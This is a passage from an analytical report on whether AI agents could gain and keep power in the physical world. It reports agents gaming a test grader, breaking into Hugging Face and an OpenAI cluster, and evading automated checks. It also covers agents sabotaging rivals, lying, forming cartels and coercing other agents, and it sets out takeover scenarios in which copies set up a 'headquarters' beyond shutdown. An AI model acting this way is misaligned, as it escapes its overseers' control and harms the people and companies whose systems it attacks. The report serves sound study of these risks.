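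The systems mostly had only one attempt at each task. When GPT-6.1-Sol repeated all 60, its average score hardly changed, but its scores on 11 tasks did. The test is therefore better evidence of these systems' general level than of any particular skill. The results may be consistent with Physical Intelligence's, since putting dishes in a sink requires much less searching, remembering and precise placement than many of the 60 tasks. Robot skills could improve as suddenly as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, but in late 2026 even the best system failed at most of these tasks.

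### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Using force often takes less dexterity than doing housework. In Russia's war against Ukraine, small drones were causing most battlefield casualties by 2025, according to widely reported estimates. Ground robots, mostly small vehicles on wheels or tracks, carried supplies to the front and brought back the wounded. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry taking part.

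But people operated those machines remotely. Most drones had a pilot who watched through the camera. Some could follow a target by themselves near the end of a flight, even if jamming cut the radio link, but a person had usually selected the target. People also decided where to send the machines, drove them to the front, charged and repaired them, and built replacements.

A drone that could choose its own targets would replace the pilot but none of the other people it depends on. The war is therefore limited evidence about autonomous agents. It shows that machines far too clumsy to tidy a kitchen can defeat soldiers, but not that they could keep fighting without the people who supply them.

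### Machines that other people own

Agents might not have to build robots if they could take over existing ones. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count millions of robots already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. They warn that many robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. Machines that run the same software may also share a weakness, so an intruder who could control one might be able to control many.

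Robots would be less useful to an intruder than their number suggests. A robot vacuum cleaner can't drive a truck, and its owner can switch it off. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about future robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run advanced AI on their own computers. Such a robot could do many jobs and would keep working if someone cut its connection. Humanoid robots are the most obvious candidates, but the market for them was still at an early stage in 2025.

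The researchers recommend building robots for specific jobs, setting minimum security standards and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Specialised robots would help because an intruder who took over a window-cleaning robot could do little with it except clean windows. But buyers may prefer one robot that can do everything, and the researchers say that nearly all, if not all, comprehensive restrictions would make a country less competitive.

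RAND also ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined robot insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the participants' priorities were tougher infrastructure, faster analysis of AI and computer systems, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Preparation matters partly because, as Vermeer and colleagues point out, if robots have taken over much of the repair work, there may be too few trained people left to restore damaged services.

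### Experiments on persuasion

Agents could act physically by persuading people to do manual work or operate machines for them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people, using four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

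The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did, although the humans had good reasons to try hard. In most of the human groups, the most successful persuaders could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the political positions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
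|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to rule out chance.

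The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Groups that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from a deeper understanding of people, but AI systems don't have to write slowly outside an experiment.

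In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising company that had worked for the charity for years. They raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

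### From a donation to a job

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from working for an AI system for months, especially if the work is illegal. The donors made a single, risk-free decision to support a well-known charity, whereas a person who commits crimes risks prison, has many chances to reconsider, and may talk to a friend or a lawyer. The participants had also volunteered for a study and had no relationship with the persuader. A stranger, whether human or artificial, might find it harder to win someone over from a person they know and trust.

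Agents might overcome some of these obstacles by talking to the same people every day. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep renewing the effect or people would get tired of them. The experiments also measured average changes, but agents would need only a few very committed helpers.

Approaching many people to find those helpers would make secrecy difficult. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help with something clearly illegal, and one in 100 would report the request. An agent that approached a million people would find about 100 helpers, but about 10,000 people would report it. An agent with a better world model could judge more accurately whom to approach, and so could safely recruit more allies.

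Agents may hardly need to persuade people to do lawful work. An AI system with money could pay for a great deal of ordinary work, and employees don't have to share their employer's goals or even know all of them. Hiring people is the most plausible way for agents to get physical things done with today's technology. It works only as long as banks, suppliers and authorities allow it, and workers who discover that they are helping to overpower humanity have good reason to resign.

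Human allies can still be decisive, as the Tlaxcalans were for Cortés, but the Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Mexica before he arrived. Agents would similarly find it easier to exploit an existing conflict than to create loyalty from nothing.

### Who would keep the power on

Agents run on computers, which need constant electricity and, eventually, spare parts. People operate the grid, replace failed equipment, make chips and mine the raw materials. If these workers stopped, some systems would fail within hours or days, while others would decline over years. If a tenth of the agents' working computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years.

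This dependence was part of RAND's 2025 analysis of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, says his team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team assumed that an AI might try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible.

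According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without human support, because society would collapse before the last people died.

The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. In this report's terms, the AI would need both social cooperation and physical competence, since it would need people's help at first and would then have to manage without them.

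The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that RAND overestimated what an AI would need to cause human extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI could take control without killing most people and cause extinction later if it wanted to. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. The country then surrendered. The paper also argues that an AI could hire people for work that RAND expected to require capable robots.

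The Observatory is right that gaining control takes far fewer deaths than extinction. But the bombing of Rotterdam didn't defeat the Netherlands by itself. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch had good reason to expect more bombing. The occupiers then relied on Dutch officials, police and workers to run the country, and lost control when Germany was defeated in 1945. A credible threat can win control quickly, but keeping control usually requires many people to carry on working.

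The same point weakens the Observatory's argument about time. A defender of its position says in the discussion under the post that an AI in control could take billions of years to carry out its plans. That is true only if its machines last that long or it can replace them. Until it can replace them, waiting gives people more opportunities to stop cooperating.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could make more robots, agents might escape this dependence. Forethought has tried to estimate how fast that could happen. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill, describes an "industrial explosion" with three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then autonomous machines build copies of themselves. Finally, machines make products with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an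 economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

A physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* gives a slower estimate. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity and machines, and the mines and power stations that supply it need steel. From these tables he calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if labour were free and they reinvested their output. He arrives at a doubling time of roughly one year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

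A simplified calculation shows what such an estimate depends on. Imagine machines worth 1 unit that supply all their own energy and materials. In a year they can build new machines worth *s*, while a share *d* of the existing ones wears out. The machines then grow at a rate of *s* − *d*, and their doubling time in years is

*T* = ln 2 / (*s* − *d*)

If *s* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the machines double in about a year. If they wear out four times as fast, doubling takes about 1.7 years. If *s* is smaller than *d*, they gradually disappear.

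A million robots that doubled in number every year would reach four billion after 12 years, giving humans years to respond. With weekly doubling, they would reach that number in 12 weeks, so humans would have very little time to respond.

The physicist also says that cheap, disposable infrastructure would make more sense in a rapidly growing economy. If everything doubles each year, a power station's share of the total falls about a thousandfold in ten years, so it hardly matters whether the station lasts for 15 years or 50.

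The one-year estimate's most important assumption is that labour is free. Robots would have to replace people in every essential job, including repairs in awkward places and work nobody has written down. The results from *WorldLeague* suggest that robots are far from able to do this. The tables also describe today's industries, with their human workers and supply chains, so they may be a poor guide to an economy thousands of times larger.

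A single missing part could limit how fast robots multiply. Suppose robots could make everything except their chips, and human-run factories supplied enough chips for 100,000 new robots a year. A population of 100,000 robots would then grow to at most 1.1 million in ten years, compared with 102 million if it doubled every year. If people stopped supplying chips, the robots would last only as long as their chip stocks and existing machines did.

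A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, suggests that biological robots could avoid this problem. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without global supply chains, so very fast self-replication is physically possible. But a fly needs only food and suitable surroundings, and turning fly-like creatures into machines that can build a mine or a chip factory would take technology that nobody has.

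Agents that only wanted to survive without people wouldn't need such rapid growth. They would need *s* to be at least as large as *d*, so that they could replace what wore out. A small, slow industry might be enough for that, especially if it used simpler chips and had large stocks of spare parts, but it would still have to cover every essential step from the mine to the finished computer. The estimates of doubling times are therefore more useful for judging how quickly agents could outgrow humans than whether they could manage without them.

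### Gaining control and keeping it

Agents probably wouldn't need physical competence of their own to gain control. Someone or something must be able to use force if people resist, but this could be an army that follows a leader who relies on the agents, or armed machines that people built. Cooperation and world-modelling can therefore substitute for physical competence at this stage. As in a coup, relying on soldiers is risky because they could refuse orders, unless automated forces replace them.

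Keeping control is harder than seizing it because people have more time to refuse. Agents could still keep control without many robots if enough people kept working for pay, out of fear, or because they expected everyone else to obey, as under a human dictator. But the people who keep the electricity flowing could shut the agents down if they acted together, so the agents would have to stop them from organising. That threat would matter less if robots could do more of the essential jobs.

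Agents would need full physical competence, meaning machines that can maintain and replace themselves, only if they wanted to do without people altogether. Today's robots are nowhere near that level. They are much closer to being useful in combat, where drones with human support already do a great deal of damage. Agents may therefore be able to help seize power well before they can do without people.

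## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another. Over five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to work together or attack anyone. The chess engines and robots described so far mostly act alone, so this episode is some of the best evidence of what AI agents can do as a group.

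OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem). OpenAI published its own account the same day.

### A shared obstacle

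The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

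On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it.

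The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, as the agents hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. On 11 July one of them found a first way in, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it.

OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

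### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent the new agent its notes so that it could continue the research. The new agent split the problem into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

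The agents also developed rules. A project could have an owner, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to tell them to stop. In one case, an owner stopped responding, and a file that it owned and its team needed disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked it and left it in charge.

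Such rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. OpenAI describes a similar case in which one agent blocked another's work with constant updates and ignored requests to pause.

Some inventions spread from agent to agent. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main message list had become too long. It told others how to use it, and the practice spread. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages with a cryptographic key that let others check who had written them. At least 19 agents adopted this, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

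This is a small example of cumulative culture. Agents used tools and findings left by other agents, some of which had already stopped running, and improved on them within hours. They could copy programs exactly, so little was lost when one agent reused another's work. The group was also large enough that an idea could appear again after failing once.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent tried a method that could crash it permanently, and the others never heard from it again. They then warned everybody not to repeat the method.

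METR describes the volunteers' reasoning as altruistic, referring to what they wrote and did, not to any feelings. In many cases the volunteer also had little to lose. It often believed that it had already failed, because it had seen its flag and expected the grader to notice. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

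An agent that still had something to lose could decide differently. One agent thought of setting up automatic messages that would tell the board about the grader after the sender had finished. Several others tried this, at some risk to their own results. Shortly before the first agent finished, it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group, and deleted its own automatic message.

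Even so, METR noticed no agents free-riding by using the group's findings while working only on their own tasks. Most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

### Why so many joined

METR had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, 25 had an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. METR did not check the sorting closely.

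Self-interest explains much of the agents' cooperation. They had different tasks but faced the same obstacle, so a way round it found by one agent would have helped all the others. A human group with the same incentives might also have shared its findings.

The agents also influenced one another. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to harm real systems. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation, although the third agent had no authority to give it.

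OpenAI thinks training contributed. It trains its models to pass parts of a task to other agents through an official tool. Its technical report on the incident says that, in rare cases, agents without this tool learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that the training then reinforced the habit. The more serious forms, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, became much more common over one training run. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that OpenAI believes its models defer to others partly because they were trained as subagents, which work for an orchestrating agent.

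Anderson also points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have followed their peers so readily because it justified what they were doing anyway. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the board, so the figure of over 90% describes a largely self-selected group.

A few agents read about the attack and declined to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

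### How the attack ended

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but could not determine which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. One agent mistook the resulting error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

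OpenAI was slower. By the time it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI then began to stop the test runs. A team at the company had seen an agent use an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled security in early July did not understand its significance.

The agents did not overpower either company, because the machines' owners could still cut off access and switch them off. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting control. METR found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, though it warns that its search could have missed stronger cases.

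The test conditions also made an attack easier. OpenAI was measuring the limits of what the models could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it was not monitoring the agents' chains of thought. Anderson says the models were also less likely to refuse hacking requests. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

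When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the tendency to break into other systems fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. They give good reason to think that ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal, but one of the world's leading AI companies ran the agents without them.

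OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

### Whether the group made the difference

METR believes the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with far more time. For example, some experiments required an agent to end its own run, so only other agents could use the result. But the group never found a general way to fool the grader, and METR can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

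There was also no comparison run of the same 1,200 agents with the same computing budget but no message board. METR's investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that the model may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

Groups of agents look less impressive in experiments that control the amount of computing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, as Anderson reports, compared a coordinated swarm with independent agents that each searched their own section of a program for security flaws. The two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In this kind of search, then, twice as many agents find roughly twice as many flaws, whereas under Lanchester's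 square law a force that doubles in size becomes four times as strong.

Anderson gives two reasons why groups might still do better in a real attack. One is speed. A hundred agents that work for a day use about as much computing as one agent that works for a hundred days, but the defenders have only a day to notice them.

The other is that agents can combine discoveries. A flaw in one section of a program can be found by searching that section alone, but an attack may need several discoveries together. Suppose that it needs two, and that each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of making each discovery. If the agents can't communicate, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that at least one does so is

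1 − (1 − *p*²)^*n*

If they share everything, it is enough that somebody makes each discovery:

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]²

If a task requires two discoveries and each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of making each one, the group succeeds about 22% of the time if the agents work alone and 99% of the time if they share discoveries. The attack on Hugging Face partly worked this way. One agent posted a discovery, others reproduced it, and another agent then got much further.

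The calculation assumes that agents succeed and fail independently. If all 100 were copies that always had the same ideas, they would do no better than one agent, which has a 0.25% chance of making both discoveries. Sharing would add nothing, because each would already know what the others knew. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because chance and different tasks lead them to try different things.

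### When tasks conflict

Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals. It gave several copies of the same Claude model a shared program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. According to Anderson, the agents often tried to stop or shut down their rivals, and some sabotaged them with increasingly aggressive software that copied itself.

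Training affects this too. In a competitive version of the vending-machine test described earlier, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training that taught the model to run a business and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without that material.

Anderson also describes unauthorised cooperation by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's, but it makes one company's training less likely to be the whole explanation.

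Anderson goes further and argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. His argument has three parts:

1. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to seek helpers.
2. If agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious ones have more reason to spread them.
3. When people or accidents break groups up, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

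The July incident gives some support to the first part, because the agents that looked for help were mostly those that were stuck, and to the third, because agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier one. But as Anderson acknowledges, the group kept to its modest goal of passing a test. An ambitious goal could also put other agents off, for example by conflicting with their own tasks, so it is far from clear that such goals would spread best.

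### Persuasion, lies and threats between agents

If agents give way to their peers as easily as some did in July, a single agent might be able to steer many others. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of agents in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In three of their five scenarios, one agent asked a second to approve something the second had good reason to reject: a plan that broke data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from the registered research plan. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could cause trouble for the other agent or put a named person at risk.

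In a fourth scenario, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The table gives the results for all four scenarios. The second column includes every conversation in which the researchers told the agent to use the method. The third includes only those in which the agent tried to use it and followed its instructions.

| Method | Rise in approvals, all conversations (percentage points) | Rise in approvals, genuine attempts only (percentage points) | Won its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
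|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 | 36 | 70% | 13% |
| Persuasion | 19 | 18 | 36% | 35% |
| Coercion | 6 | 15 | 54% | 45% |

Without these instructions, the agent got its preferred meeting time in only 3% of negotiations. Persuasion and coercion often backfired because the agent turned down a compromise and ended up with no meeting. The figure for failed talks under coercion is probably somewhat too high because those negotiations had fewer turns.

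Lies worked much better than threats. When an overseeing agent rejected a request after a threat, it identified the pressure as coercion 80% of the time and usually added that this didn't affect its decision. It was much worse at noticing false statements that it couldn't check, so an agent that resists threats may still be easy to deceive.

In the last scenario, two research agents shared a forum, and one tried to persuade the other to pursue an unproductive line of work. On average, this made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself. Copies might be especially good at persuading one another, or Claude Sonnet 4.6 might be persuasive in general, since it was also among the most effective at persuading other models.

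Smith and colleagues told the agents to influence each other, so their results show that agents can do this, but not how often they would do it unprompted. Instructed agents could also try again after a rejection, while the comparison ended at the first decision, so the extra chances may explain some of the rise in approvals. The study covers only pairs of agents. In a larger group, one agent's lie could spread through others that believe it, or an agent that knows it is false could expose it.

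### Similar minds and shared mistakes

The board's quick growth gives some support for the view that identical copies cooperate easily. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests they could fill in the gaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Cooperation didn't require exact copies, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a board that another model had started.

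But the same similarity could have helped a mistake last. The whole effort rested on a false belief about the grader, which agents passed on to newcomers as fact. They couldn't easily test it, because an agent stopped running once it had handed in its answer. In another case, an agent saw two waves of computer resets, predicted when the next would come, and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at that time. The group did correct some errors, including an earlier prediction about resets, so its members did not all think alike.

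Whether agents help or fight one another seems to depend more on their goals than on how similar they are. In July the agents had compatible tasks and a shared obstacle. In Anthropic's experiment the agents were just as similar, but one could succeed only if the others failed. This is a problem for arguments that rest on the number of copies an AI system could make, since a million copies with conflicting tasks may not act together.

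Differences between agents' goals offer only limited reassurance, because the agents might all see human control as an obstacle, just as the July agents all saw the grader as one. They could work together until they had removed human control and turn against each other only afterwards, when people could no longer take advantage of the conflict.

People could try to divide the agents sooner. For most of the five days, any agent could post on the July board under any name, and some agents obeyed orders without asking who had given them. A defender who had found the board might have told the whole group to stop, or spread false information about the grader. Either would have become harder as more agents began to sign their messages.

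OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If the exercises work, fewer agents should join an attack when another agent invites them. But Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation by other agents may hold on to their current goals more firmly, which could make them harder for people to correct.

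## Published arguments about how AI systems could win

Most published arguments about AI takeover are older than the attack on Hugging Face, and many start from a comparison between species rather than from anything AI systems have done. Humans surpassed chimpanzees and now decide what happens to them, so AI systems that surpassed humans in the same way might decide what happens to humans.

### The argument from human dominance

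Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. A cognitive advantage explains this dominance.
3. AI systems could gain a comparable advantage over humans.
4. AI systems could therefore dominate humans.

Humans dominate chimpanzees and most other large animals, but they have much less control over rats and mosquitoes, which survive determined attempts to get rid of them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, notes that elephants don't rule gnats either. Like chimpanzees, humans are large and breed slowly, so chimpanzees are probably the better comparison for how humans would fare against AI.

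The claim that a cognitive advantage explains human dominance is harder to defend. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that it rests on a single case, since smarter animals don't generally rule less smart ones. Chimpanzees, for example, don't rule leopards. The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold other animals haven't reached, and leaves open whether there is a similar threshold above humans. One commenter suggests the threshold was the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and another suggests it was shelter and food storage.

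A commenter there quotes a passage from *Better without AI* in which David Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman attributes their later increase in power to cultural evolution rather than greater innate intelligence. Another commenter replies that such arguments underestimate early humans, who already depended on techniques such as cooking and grinding that they had to learn from others. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that natural selection shaped the human capacity for culture directly, and that genes and culture have influenced each other for over a million years.

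If Henrich is right, much of humans' cognitive advantage is a talent for learning from one another. The argument then survives, but it requires AI systems to surpass humans at accumulating and sharing knowledge. A machine that was only better at solving puzzles might not be dangerous.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that AI systems could ever be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, but humans have concepts from physics and computing that would apply to any future intelligence. This is a real difference, but a general understanding of an opponent may not help much in a conflict, just as an amateur can know how a chess engine works and still fail to predict its next move.

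Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not account for the two sides' starting positions. People design AI systems and control their electricity, whereas chimpanzees never designed human brains or controlled the human food supply. Grace knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually outweigh any disadvantage in money, allies, social standing or trust. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore makes an AI takeover conceivable without showing how it would happen. Four published positions offer explanations, each based on a different capability.

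### Inventing better weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, base their argument on intellect. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in their book that humans who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams cites Yudkowsky's older remark that almost everything around us except the air is a product of human brains.

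The book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", discusses how an AI inside a computer could threaten people and how long it would need to gain a decisive technological advantage. The online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, considers technologies an advanced AI might realistically develop.

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) summarises what he calls the standard argument, in which an AI with Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" designs weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can defeat human armies. The AI avoids any attempt that people could detect and stop. World-modelling would supply the physical competence it initially lacked, and a single system might be enough to defeat humans.

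Grace thinks such arguments often confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of discoveries made by people who lived between them, and because of trade and communication with other people.

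In Grace's view, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would add almost nothing to the world's technology by itself. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

This is a good objection to the idea that an AI slightly above human level could quickly gain power through its inventions. It is much weaker when applied to the superintelligent systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because Grace accepts that a system on the scale of a society could match a society's achievements.

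But thinking is only part of the work. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and that an AI thinks *k* times as fast as people do. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, even instant thought only doubles the project's speed, but if thinking takes 99% of the time, the project could become up to 100 times as fast. Much of the Manhattan Project's workforce built and ran factories, so faster physicists would have saved only some of the time.

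A cleverer designer could also find a weapon that needs no large factories. The argument depends mostly on whether such a weapon exists, whether an AI could design it without many slow experiments, and whether it would give the AI control rather than just cause harm. Nobody knows the answers, so treating this route as certain or impossible would be a mistake.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky, who co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, argues that AI systems could win without being cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, and estimates how many copies its developer could run, basing his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

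Training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run copies of it for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for one year. They would equal about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people and outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. Copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so their number might reach billions.

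The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million copies. If the developer had trained the system in three months rather than a year, the computers used for training could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, provided they had enough memory. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes only about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. But he says that her central assumptions as a whole would give more copies, because training would also take more computing power.

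Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, although slow software or physical processes might hold them back.

People could switch the computers off, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would behave well at first, while companies ran more and more of them. The copies would then need a "headquarters", a place with computers that nobody could shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make it look as if a company's computers were doing their normal work. If the copies also had weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries.

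Running fewer copies would not necessarily be safer, because the world would then have many computers that could run AI but weren't. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system that hacked into enough of these computers could copy itself, earn money and rent more. In either case, the headquarters would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts until machines could do that work.

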